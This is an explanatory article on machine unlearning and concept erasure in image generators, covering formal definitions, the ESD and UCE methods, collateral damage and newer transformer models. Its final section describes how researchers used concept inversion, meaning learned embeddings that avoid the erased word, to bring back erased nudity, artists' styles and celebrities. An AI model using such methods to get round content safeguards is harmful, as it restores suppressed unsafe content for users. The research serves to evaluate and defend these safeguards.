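# Unlearning concepts, people and dangerous knowledge in generative AI as a way to manage risk

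## What it means to unlearn a concept

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that chosen data, knowledge or content no longer shapes what it does. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015. Most early work addressed a legal problem. European data protection law lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and a company that had already trained a model on that data needed a way to comply without discarding the model. Generative models, which produce text or pictures instead of sorting inputs into categories, broadened the range of things people want to remove. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) lists current targets including toxic language, copyrighted novels, artists' styles, and knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

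### One request, three targets

Most of these uses amount to asking a model to forget something. What that means, and how hard it is, depends on the target, which might be a photograph, a person or the idea of nudity.

A photograph is a record in the training data, so someone can identify exactly which file to remove. This may still take a lot of work, because collections scraped from the web contain many copies of popular pictures. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites an estimate that almost a third of the two billion images used to train the first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, are near duplicates. But the copies are countable, and a thorough search produces a list of files to remove.

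When the concept is a person, it is hard to say where the list of images to delete should end. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, ask whether a company removing someone from an image generator should delete only portraits of that person alone, or also family photographs and pictures where the person happens to stand in the background. Searching captions for the person's name is an unreliable way to find the images. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, searched Stable Diffusion's training data for celebrities, politicians and art styles, and found that only about 60 percent of the images whose captions mention a name show that person or style. They also estimated that a model needs 200 to 600 pictures, depending on the subject and the model, before it can produce a recognisable imitation.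 If that is right, overlooking a few dozen pictures may not matter much, but overlooking a thousand would. Repeatedly retraining a generator with more or fewer pictures of one person would have cost millions of dollars, so they instead compared people who already had different numbers of pictures in the data. This assumes that a hundred photographs of one person improve a model's imitation about as much as a hundred of another.

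The boundary is even vaguer in text. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that "Forget Stephen King" could refer to the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them, or other people's discussion of the adaptations.

Nudity has no agreed boundary. People who agree about pornography will disagree about life drawings, medical diagrams and beach photographs, which all contain some nudity. Deleting the pictures that everyone agrees on might not be enough, because a generator combines what it has learned from other pictures. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data included no unlicensed studio pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still produce a recognisable Mickey because the data included people's own snapshots from places like Disney World. Deleting more widely would remove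 other concepts too. To be sure of removing Spiderman, one might have to delete everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. Similarly, removing nudity might require deleting pictures of human bodies in general.

### What the weights hold

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts a little at a time over a very large number of examples. Developers can adjust a finished model further with a smaller set of data, which is called fine-tuning. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its weights are available to download.

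In a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, the training examples are pictures with captions. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a training step roughly as follows: the algorithm adds random noise to a picture, has the model predict the noise, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of the prediction. To generate a picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and subtracts the noise it predicts in many small steps, each guided by the user's text. No training step stores the picture itself. The version of Stable Diffusion they tested had 890 million weights for 160 million training images, or between five and six weights per picture. The weights mostly capture regularities common to many pictures, which is why the model can produce a recognisable Barack Obama that matches no single photograph in its data.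 But it can also reproduce a few training pictures almost exactly. Working from the 350,000 most duplicated images, Nasr and colleagues generated 175 million pictures and recovered just over a hundred near-copies. From Imagen, a larger Google model, they recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images, and also three that appeared in the data only once.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and training shifts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Here too the weights are far smaller than the data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model whose 8 billion weights take up about 32 gigabytes and whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. They measured how much a model can store by training small models on random strings, which have no patterns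 to learn and can only be memorised, and got about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, if it holds for larger models, the 8-billion-weight model could store 3.6 gigabytes verbatim, roughly a two-thousandth of its training text. Models memorise some texts much more than others. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most books, but they extracted *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

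A concept can't be erased from a model the way a record can be erased from a database, leaving the rest untouched. Each training example changed many weights, and each weight reflects many examples. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes a model's contents as statistical relationships that feed a partly random process of generation. Models hold memorised passages in some form, and courts have not agreed on how to classify this. In 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

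### The formal test

Researchers can't inspect a model's weights to confirm that a picture is gone, so they define success by comparison with a retrained model. They divide the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is all the rest. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Good unlearning should produce a model that matches this reference, with a small fraction of the computation needed for retraining.

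Chance complicates the comparison. Training begins from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data give two different models. One therefore has to compare the whole range of models that each procedure might produce. Write D for the training data, S for the forget set, A for the training algorithm and U for the unlearning algorithm. In the definition that Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, adapt from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a computation discloses about any one person, U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

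Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

For any property a model might have, its probability among unlearned models may differ from its probability among retrained ones by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose 20 percent of retrained models would finish a certain sentence with a certain name. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.01, the share among unlearned models has to fall between about 17 and 23 percent. The same values also limit how well an examiner can tell which procedure produced a given model. If the examiner is as likely to mistake an unlearned model for a retrained one as the reverse, the error rate will be at least 47 percent, compared with 50 percent for blind guessing.

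When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is called exact. The only known way to achieve this in a neural network is to retrain all or part of it. One design trains several sub-models on separate portions of the data and retrains only those that saw any of the forget set, but if the forget set is scattered across every portion, they must all be retrained. Other methods are approximate, and in general nobody can derive their ε and δ. Researchers can estimate them by experiment, as the 2024 paper did for a competition in which nearly 1,200 teams tried to make an age-guessing model forget some of the faces it had learned from. The estimate requires many retrained models, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model, where even one may cost too much. Partly for this reason, *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng,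 Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rejects the retrained reference for generative models. The definition is still in use, for example in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026).

Unlearning also removes less than the word "forget" suggests. Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that has learned to recognise shapes, and a forget set containing two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognises circles, because plenty of others remain in the training data, but fails on the star, because few similar examples remain. Correct unlearning has to reproduce both outcomes. This seems the right standard for a single photograph. To unlearn nudity, however, the forget set would have to contain every instance in the training data, and Triantafillou and colleagues concede that it may not be possible to specify that set in practice.

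Developers train language models in stages, and the order of those stages also affects unlearning. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied identical unlearning steps to one dataset, the forget set. The models drifted apart within a few steps. The damage to their scores on a school mathematics test varied by more than 20 percent with the order, and forgetting was slowest when the forget set had come last in training. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the gap between models trained in different orders grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps, so the same procedure cannot bring them all to one reference model. The result covers only methods that use the forget set alone, which need less compute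 and are the ones that developers of large models mostly use.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues separate two aims that are both called "unlearning". Removal takes the influence of specific training data out of the weights, and the sure way to do it is to delete the data and retrain. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, whether or not the knowledge behind them is gone. A developer can suppress outputs by fine-tuning or editing the model, or by leaving it unchanged and adding filters that block requests or answers. Most unlearning of generative models is suppression. It costs far less than retraining, and it can at least target a concept like nudity, for which nobody has a list of the relevant training files.

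Removing data from training and suppressing it in a model's output solve different problems. A company might delete every record of somebody's phone number and retrain, and the new model could still produce the number because it learned from millions of others what phone numbers look like. If the company suppresses the number instead, it may stay in the weights. Which failure matters depends on the complaint. Someone who objects that a company used their photographs without consent has a claim about training, which a filter doesn't address, while someone who fears what a chatbot will tell strangers cares about the output. The five mismatches that Bogen and colleagues find between unlearning and the policy goals people attach to it all involve this gap. Suppression can also require the knowledge it hides, since a filter that blocks Spiderman has to recognise him.

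Changing a model's weights does not by itself amount to removal. The standard example is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the model's error on the forget set instead of lowering it. Too much gradient ascent causes collateral damage to unrelated abilities, so developers usually add a term that holds performance on the retain set steady. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classifies gradient ascent among the methods that intend removal, then reviews evidence that many such methods behave in practice like suppression.

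### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues would settle the confusion by using "unlearning" only for defined data and judging it against the retrained reference. They would call refusals, filters and the blocking of dangerous topics something else, such as suppression, editing or alignment. They worry most about evidence, because many evaluations count a model as having forgotten when it stops giving the reference answer. A model that refuses everything passes these tests, even though a retrained model would often still get the answer partly right. They imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems. Asked to unlearn them, the developer makes the model refuse those problems, but the model keeps the general skill it learned from the solutions. Under the strict definition, the developer must remove that skill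 too, unless the retrained reference would have had it anyway.

In their 2026 paper, Triantafillou and colleagues propose the reverse, using "untraining" for defined data and "unlearning" for concepts and behaviour. They reason that learning means generalising beyond the examples, so its opposite should also reach beyond the forget set. They too worry about misapplied tests. A common test checks whether an outsider can tell that particular examples were in the training data, but a model could pass it and still have the whole concept, learned from other examples.

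The two proposals agree that there are two problems needing different tests, but they apply the word "unlearning" to opposite ones. General usage has followed neither. Feng and colleagues use the word for both individual samples and concepts, while admitting that concepts have no unified standard of success. Their definition assumes an ideal judge that can always tell whether an output contains the concept, but for nudity, making that judgement is much of the difficulty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Highlights from FPF's July 2025 Technologist Roundtable* (2025), which summarises a meeting of academics and data protection regulators, extends the term from models to the whole systems around them. Yoon and colleagues themselves call an umbrella term with qualifiers a reasonable compromise, provided that each qualifier commits its user to a particular guarantee. From here on, "unlearning"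 has the broad sense, "removal" and "suppression" specify which kind, and "concept erasure" means unlearning aimed at a kind of content, such as nudity or an artist's style.

### How content comes back

Content that seemed to be gone can return in three ways. A paraphrase or a question in another language can get the answer that the direct question no longer does. The user can supply some of the facts in the prompt, and the model fills in the rest from patterns it still has, as when it infers the state of a person's health from public details about them. A little fine-tuning, sometimes on unrelated data, can also restore what the unlearning had suppressed, which is known as relearning.

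Relearning also works as a test of unlearning. Yoon and colleagues recommend applying the same harmless fine-tuning to the unlearned model and to a reference model retrained without the content. If the content reappears only in the unlearned model, its influence had remained in the weights.

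## Erasing nudity and artistic styles from Stable Diffusion

The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced any picture it classified as unsafe with a black one. Users could switch the filter off because the code and weights were public. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit pictures from the training data and trained again, which took 150,000 hours of graphics processor time, but the new model still produced nudity. Researchers therefore looked for a way to change the weights of a finished model with little computation. Most later work follows the pattern of two methods from 2023. One trains the model a little further, and the other solves an equation. Both depend on how the generator turns text into a picture.

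### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion consists of a text encoder, a network called a U-Net, and a decoder. The text encoder splits a prompt, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh", into tokens and converts each token into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that captures some of its meaning. Stable Diffusion then draws random noise in the form of a latent, a compressed version of a picture, because working on every pixel would take far more computation. The U-Net uses the embeddings to predict the noise in the latent. Stable Diffusion subtracts part of that noise and passes the result back to the U-Net, usually for 30 to 50 rounds. The decoder then expands the cleaned latent into a full-size picture.

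In each round the U-Net makes a conditional prediction, which uses the prompt, and an unconditional prediction, which uses an empty prompt. The difference between them is the prompt's contribution, and the generator exaggerates it:

guided prediction = unconditional + α × (conditional − unconditional)

If the conditional prediction for one number in the latent is 0.5 and the unconditional prediction is 0.2, then with α at 7.5, a common setting, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, makes pictures follow their prompts closely.

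The prompt reaches the U-Net through cross-attention layers. For each patch of the picture, such a layer computes a query q, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch contains so far. For each token of the prompt, it multiplies the embedding by one matrix, W_k, to get a key k, and by another, W_v, to get a value v. It scores the query against every key, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The output for the patch is the weighted average of the values:

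output = softmax(q kᵀ) v

A patch where the cat's face is forming matches the key for "cat" best, so the layer adds mostly the value for "cat" there. Keys control where a word affects the picture, and values control what it adds. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers and therefore 32 key and value matrices. *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026) allows its editing programs to change only these matrices. The U-Net's other layers don't use the text directly. In self-attention, for example, the patches exchange information only with one another.

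### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which trains a model to apply guidance in reverse. They wanted a picture to become less probable the more strongly it shows the unwanted concept. With x for a picture, c for the concept and η (eta) for the strength of the erasure, that is

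P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c|x)^η

By Bayes' rule, P(c|x) is proportional to P(x|c)/P(x). A diffusion model's noise prediction also stands in for the gradient of a log probability, which gives the direction in which a picture becomes more likely. Taking logs and gradients turns the division into a subtraction, and the new model gets this target for its conditional prediction:

target = unconditional − η × (conditional − unconditional)

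Both predictions on the right come from the original model. With the numbers above, the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1 at η = 1 and −0.7 at η = 3. If the unconditional prediction stays at 0.2 after training with η = 1, ordinary guidance multiplies a difference of −0.3 instead of 0.3. The guided prediction for the concept is then −2.05 instead of 2.45, so asking for the concept steers the picture away from it.

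The training uses two copies of the model, one of them frozen. In each step, the trainable copy partly generates a picture from the concept's name. The frozen copy makes its two predictions for that picture, and the algorithm adjusts the trainable copy to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the target. A thousand steps are enough, and the only input is a short text such as "nudity" or an artist's name. Nobody has to list the training pictures that show nudity, but there is also no retrained model to compare the result with. ESD is a form of suppression because the target comes from the original model's knowledge of the concept, and the training changes only how the model responds to the concept.

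Which layers to train depends on the concept. To erase a style, Gandikota and colleagues train only the cross-attention layers, so the change takes effect mainly when the prompt names the artist. When they trained the other layers to erase Van Gogh, features of his style also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles. To erase nudity, they train everything except the cross-attention layers, because Stable Diffusion often generates nudity from prompts that never mention it.

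On Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, as counted by an automatic detector called NudeNet. The model with nudity erased produced 134, or 83 percent fewer. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was retrained on filtered data, produced 417.

These counts vary a good deal between papers. A later paper by largely the same group reported that ESD reduced detections by 64 percent on the same prompts. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counted 665 detections from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 123 after ESD. Armpits, bellies and feet made up about 300 of the original 665 and 81 of the remaining 123. A photograph of a swimmer could add to the total, so a low score may mean that the model draws people with more clothes on, which is a broader change than most people mean by removing nudity.

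Gandikota and colleagues tested the erasure of artistic styles with 13 participants, who gave about 170 responses each on average. Participants saw five real works by an artist and one more image, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Other real works by the artist averaged 3.85. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for real works by a similar artist, so people found the imitations convincing. After erasure, the average for the model's images fell to 1.12. The study covered only four artists and one manga series, but this drop is much larger than the gap between an artist's own work and a similar artist's.

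Erasing whole objects was harder. The researchers erased ten everyday classes one at a time, generated 500 pictures per class and ran an image classifier on them. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 78.2 percent of pictures before erasure and 12.6 percent after. Its accuracy on the nine classes not being erased also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. Erasing the French horn worked almost completely, but it cut accuracy on the other nine classes from 75.8 to 49.4 percent. The classifier still recognised churches in 54.2 percent of pictures after they were erased, because the training removed the crosses but left the buildings.

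A larger η gives stronger erasure, but the damage grows faster than the erasure. In a test on nudity, η = 1 removed 83 percent of cases and lowered classification accuracy on ordinary objects by 7 percent. Setting η to 3 removed 88 percent with a 14 percent reduction in accuracy, and η = 10 removed 92 percent with a 34 percent reduction.

Gandikota and colleagues also wrote that users could not easily circumvent the erasure, even with access to the weights. Later work on the return of erased concepts contradicted this claim. ESD remains a standard point of comparison, for example in *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which treats erasure as a reward optimisation problem.

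### Editing the matrices directly

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced, involves no training at all. It computes new key and value matrices in less than a minute. For each concept to erase, the user picks a replacement. An artist's name might get the key and value of the word "art", while "nudity" gets those of an empty prompt. The user also lists concepts to preserve. For each of the matrices, the method then looks for a W that comes as close as possible to all these requests at once:

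minimise Σ_erase ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ_preserve ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

Here c_i is the embedding of a concept to erase, c_i* that of its replacement, and c_j that of a concept to preserve. This is a least-squares problem, the kind used to fit a line to points, and it has an exact solution:

W = (Σ_erase W_old c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_preserve W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_erase c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_preserve c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

An example with two numbers per embedding shows what the formula does. Let W_old be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Suppose the concept to erase is (1, 0), its replacement is (0, 1), and the one concept on the preserve list is (0.6, 0.8). Writing matrices row by row, the first bracket comes to [0.36, 0.48; 1.48, 0.64]. The second comes to [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64], and its inverse is [1, −0.75; −0.75, 2.125]. Their product is

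W = [0, 0.75; 1, 0.25]

This matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) exactly where it was, so it meets both requests perfectly.

A neighbouring concept, (0.8, 0.6), is on neither list, but the new matrix still moves it to (0.45, 0.95), a shift of about half its length. This collateral damage happens even though the neighbour is much closer in direction to the preserved concept (16 degrees away) than to the erased one (37 degrees). The neighbour equals 0.35 times the erased concept plus 0.75 times the preserved one, and because a matrix acts on each part of a vector separately, the edit redirects the 0.35 share along with the erased concept itself. Any unlisted concept whose embedding overlaps with the erased one in this way will move. Adding (0.8, 0.6) to the preserve list would not solve the problem here, because no matrix could then meet all three requirements, and the formula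 would give a compromise that erases less.

Real embeddings have 768 numbers, which leaves much more room, but it is still limited. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and put the rest on the preserve list. They then generated pictures from 30,000 captions of everyday photographs in the COCO collection and evaluated them with two standard measures. The CLIP score rates how well a picture matches its caption. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of two collections of pictures, and is lower when they are more alike. The unedited model had a CLIP score of 31.3 and an FID of 14.5. With 100 artists erased, the figures were 30.1 and 15.1, close to the original. With 500 erased, they were 21.1 and 72.4, and the model no longer drew what people asked for. The researchers suspect that a generator needs some critical mass of artists to draw well. The size of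 the matrix may also contribute, because a matrix that takes in 768 numbers cannot redirect 500 concepts and keep another 500 unchanged.

UCE erased single objects better than ESD, leaving the erased object recognisable in an average of 2.6 percent of pictures with no loss on the other nine objects. It reduced nudity by only 49 percent, compared with 64 percent for ESD, probably because it changes only cross-attention, and this has little effect when a prompt never mentions nudity. The formula also requires the sum in the second bracket to have an inverse, which isn't guaranteed with only a few concepts in 768 dimensions. The version in *Empty SPACE* (2026) therefore has a third term that ensures an inverse exists and also helps protect other concepts.

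### How to measure collateral damage

Most papers measure collateral damage as the UCE paper did, with CLIP scores and FID on COCO captions. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue that these captions mostly describe things unrelated to the erased concept, so the scores can stay good even when the model loses closely related concepts. They erased "gun" from Stable Diffusion and then checked how often the model could still draw a phone, a camera and an umbrella, which resemble a gun in shape or in how people hold them. Their own erasure method is called TICoE, and an earlier method, Co-Erasing, trains on pictures of the unwanted concept as well as its name.

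| Method | CLIP score on COCO | Phone | Camera | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 98% | 93% | 96% |
| ESD | 0.302 | 80% | 68% | 93% |
| UCE | 0.312 | 94% | 87% | 94% |
| Co-Erasing | 0.304 | 53% | 40% | 56% |
| TICoE | 0.304 | 96% | 92% | 96% |

Co-Erasing and TICoE have the same CLIP score, but Co-Erasing lost more than half of the cameras. The general score evidently misses the kind of damage predicted in the two-number example. After the researchers erased "tench", a freshwater fish, the score for goldfish fell from 98 percent to 76 with ESD, 60 with UCE and 48 with Co-Erasing. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of five erasure methods, makes the same comparison on more concepts. The unedited model drew random concepts and concepts similar to the target equally well, except in the category of explicit content, where the comparison works differently. After erasure with ESD,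 UCE or either of two other methods, the model drew the similar concepts less well.

Li and colleagues designed the look-alike test, and their method does best on it, which is a reason for some caution. But the gap between 40 and 92 percent for cameras is too large to come from the choice of look-alikes alone.

### Newer methods on the older models

TICoE keeps ESD's reversed guidance but changes what the model trains on. A single word like "gun" covers only part of a concept, so a language model first writes a set of varied descriptions. Each training step uses a random weighted average of their embeddings, with positive weights, so that it stays within the range of the descriptions. TICoE also takes pictures of the concept generated by the original model and encodes them at several sizes, so that training can separate the features of a gun from shapes that happen to resemble one. On Stable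 Diffusion, TICoE stopped all direct requests for a gun, while ESD let 2 percent through and UCE 8 percent.

Other 2026 methods leave the weights alone and intervene while the model generates. *ActErase* first runs the model on prompts with and without the concept and records the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. It marks the few that are stronger with the concept and, during later generation, replaces them with averages from the harmless prompts. In the nudity test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, this left 6 detections out of 665, against 123 for ESD and 182 for UCE. The FID was slightly better than the original model's (16.7 against 17.0) and the CLIP score a little worse (30.4 against 31.4). Sun and colleagues still found a trade-off when erasing objects. Their method left 4 percent of churches and kept 78 percent of the other objects, while ESD left 52 percent of churches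 and kept 93 percent of the other objects.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, set out to fix the neighbour problem itself. They start from an earlier method, AdaVD, which works on the values in cross-attention. It records the value vector t of the unwanted concept and, whenever a prompt produces a similar value v, subtracts the part of v that points along t. Upman and colleagues argue that t mixes what is peculiar to the concept with visual structure that other concepts share, such as the brushwork common to many painters, and that subtracting all of it causes the damage. Their method, CARE, records the values of a few concepts to keep, places them in the rows of a matrix B, and subtracts along a different direction:

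d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

M is the number of kept concepts, I is the identity matrix and γ sets the balance between erasing and preserving. Suppose that Van Gogh's value is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number stands for what is peculiar to him and the second for brushwork he shares with other painters. Another painter's value is (0, 1). Subtracting along t, as AdaVD does at full strength, moves the other painter to (−0.48, 0.64). With (0, 1) as the only kept concept and γ = 0.2, d is (4, 0.5), which points almost entirely in the direction peculiar to Van Gogh. Subtracting along d moves the other painter only to (−0.12, 0.98). Van Gogh's own value becomes (−0.06, 0.49), so what is peculiar to him is almost gone and about four fifths of the shared brushwork remains.

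On Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing Van Gogh with CARE lowered the CLIP score of prompts that name him from 29.2 to 23.6, compared with 24.9 for AdaVD. Pictures in the style of Caravaggio differed from the original model's by an FID of 4.8, compared with 6.8 for AdaVD and 75 for MACE, an earlier method that fine-tunes the weights. However, γ must be chosen carefully, because very small values protected the kept concepts but left the target almost intact in a test on celebrities. CARE also works less well when erasing several concepts at once. When it erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, Mickey's CLIP score fell from 26.6 to 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD.

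The results of such comparisons depend heavily on who runs them. Upman and colleagues copied the scores of rival methods from the AdaVD evaluation, where AdaVD did well. When Sun and colleagues tested AdaVD on nudity, 582 of the 665 detections remained and the FID rose from 17 to 163, so AdaVD badly degraded the images and left most of the nudity. A method's published score seems to hold mainly for the concepts and settings its developers tuned it on.

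A method can also score very high on erasure while breaking the model. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) introduces CeFlune, which raised the average share of pictures without the target concept on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 14 to 97 percent, while the CLIP score fell only from 25.8 to 24.6. SAeUron reached 100 percent in the same test, but its CLIP score dropped to 14.1.

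A method that intervenes during generation can work for a company that runs the model on its own servers. It does little for an open-weight release, because anyone who downloads the weights gets the original model and has to choose to install the intervention.

### Transformer-based generators

Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022. Newer open-weight generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux replace the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture that language models use, and replace noise prediction with flow matching, in which the model predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the latent should move from noise to picture. The basic ideas of concept erasure carry over to these models after some rewriting, but scores from the old models mostly don't hold, and preservation in particular tends to get worse.

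ESD's formula can be adapted to flow matching. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, replaced the noise predictions with velocities and kept the rest of the equation, although *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) describes ESD as incompatible with flow matching because it works on predicted noise. Flux's attention layers are a bigger obstacle. Text and image tokens pass through them together, so Flux has no separate cross-attention, and ESD's rule of editing cross-attention to erase styles and the other layers to erase nudity can't be applied. UCE normally edits cross-attention too, so the Double Projections paper applied it to Flux's embedding layers instead, where it suppressed most objects but left traces of churches and gas pumps.

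The text encoder adds a further difficulty. Flux relies on T5, which encodes whole sentences, whereas the encoder in the first Stable Diffusion versions works better on single words. Several erasure methods need to know which words are close to the target, so that they can erase synonyms and protect unrelated concepts. When Fan and colleagues looked for the words nearest to "nude" among T5's embeddings, they got "lean", "deer" and "girl", so they used a language model to choose the unrelated words. Flux also uses the older type of encoder, and *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) edits only that one. The edited encoder transferred to Flux without further training, though another method of the same kind transferred poorly.

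The most systematic comparison, *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026), tested Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and two sizes of Infinity, a generator that builds pictures token by token. The style classifier in a widely used benchmark was trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it recognised the requested style in only 2 to 6 percent of pictures from the four newer models. The paper therefore used a general vision-language model instead, and its judgements matched those of two human raters on 84 of the 89 pictures where the raters agreed with each other.

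A method called BLOCK replaces the layer that carries text information into the main network. The replacement is a small network trained to give the same outputs while splitting the signal into thousands of features, of which only 32 are active for any token. To erase a concept, BLOCK finds the features that the concept's name activates and rewires them to produce the output of an empty token. Preparing the replacement took about 100 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and each erasure after that took about a second.

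Kumar and colleagues score erasure as the share of pictures, made from prompts that name the concept, in which the judge does not find it. Retention is the share of other concepts the judge still recognises, whether of the same kind (other styles, after erasing a style) or a different kind (objects, after erasing a style). For styles on Flux, BLOCK scored 89 percent on erasure and UCE 67 percent. But unedited Flux produced the requested style in only 32 percent of pictures, so it would score about 68 percent with nothing erased, which suggests that UCE had no measurable effect on styles. Objects are a better test because unedited Flux draws 95 percent of them recognisably. On objects, UCE scored 87 percent on erasure and 82 percent on retention of other objects, while BLOCK scored 93 and 97 percent. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE scored higher than BLOCK on erasing objects (84 percent to 68)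 but kept fewer of the others (82 percent to 93).

On Flux, the I2P prompts produced 605 nudity detections from the original model, 173 after UCE and 153 after BLOCK. UCE thus left 29 percent of detections, close to the 27 percent that Sun and colleagues found on Stable Diffusion 1.5, though the two teams' counts may not be exactly comparable. UCE harmed image quality much more on Flux, where it raised the FID from 21.3 to 30.7, than on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the FID rose from 17.0 to 17.5. BLOCK raised the FID on Flux only to 22.8, but its 153 remaining detections are far more than the 6 that the best method left on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

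Methods that do train the new models have similar difficulties. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, found that earlier adaptations to Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 either failed to erase harmful content reliably or erased too much. Their method trains the model towards a safe picture and away from the unwanted one at the same time. It lowered the rate of unsafe pictures in a nudity test by 17 percentage points compared with the previous best method, and in one test of erasing named people it raised the share of other celebrities preserved from 17 to 75 percent. CeFlune did about as well on Stable Diffusion 3 as on version 1.4, with 97 percent erasure and a CLIP score of 24.8, against 25.4 for the unedited model. Sun and colleagues also tried their activation method on Stable Diffusion 3 and cut the nudity rate from 7.1 to 0.3 percent. But the unedited model's FID in that test was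 71, against 17 for version 1.5, so it is hard to tell how much damage the edit did. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) presents another training-free method for flow-matching models. All of these tests used open-weight generators, mostly from 2024, and none covered the closed commercial systems of 2026.

Fan and colleagues found that in video, a concept erased from the first frame can come back in later ones, because the layers that keep frames consistent also pass the concept along. One earlier video method often removed the main subject together with the unwanted concept, and another produced clips in which almost nothing moved. Fan and colleagues' method applies the full erasure to the first frame, then uses training to keep later frames consistent with it.

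## How erased concepts return in image generators

Most published erasure scores are based on what a model draws when prompted with the erased concept's name or, for nudity, with a fixed set of benchmark prompts. A low score could mean that the model can no longer draw the concept, or only that the usual words no longer trigger it. Researchers have tried to tell which is true by using other inputs, training the edited model further, and changing its internal activity while it draws. Many erased concepts have come back in at least one of these tests.

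### Inputs that avoid the erased word

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested the seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion they knew of at the time, including ESD and UCE. They assumed an attacker who has the edited weights and some pictures of the concept but does not change the weights. Since there are far more possible embeddings than real words, they used an algorithm to search for an embedding that belongs to no existing word but makes the edited model draw the concept. They call this concept inversion.

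Averaged over the seven methods, a classifier recognised the erased object in 10 percent of pictures made with ordinary prompts and 58 percent of those made with learned embeddings, compared with 78 percent for the unedited model. Learned embeddings also raised recognition of two erased film stars from 8 to 67 percent. In a study with 50 participants, the average rating for how well pictures matched an artist's style rose from 1.3 to 3.7 out of 5. For nudity, the average count of exposed body parts rose from 26 to 171, above the unedited model's 100.

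Pham and colleagues wrote that all seven methods could be fully circumvented, but in their results one of them, Forget-Me-Not, still produced almost no chain saws, churches or springer spaniels.

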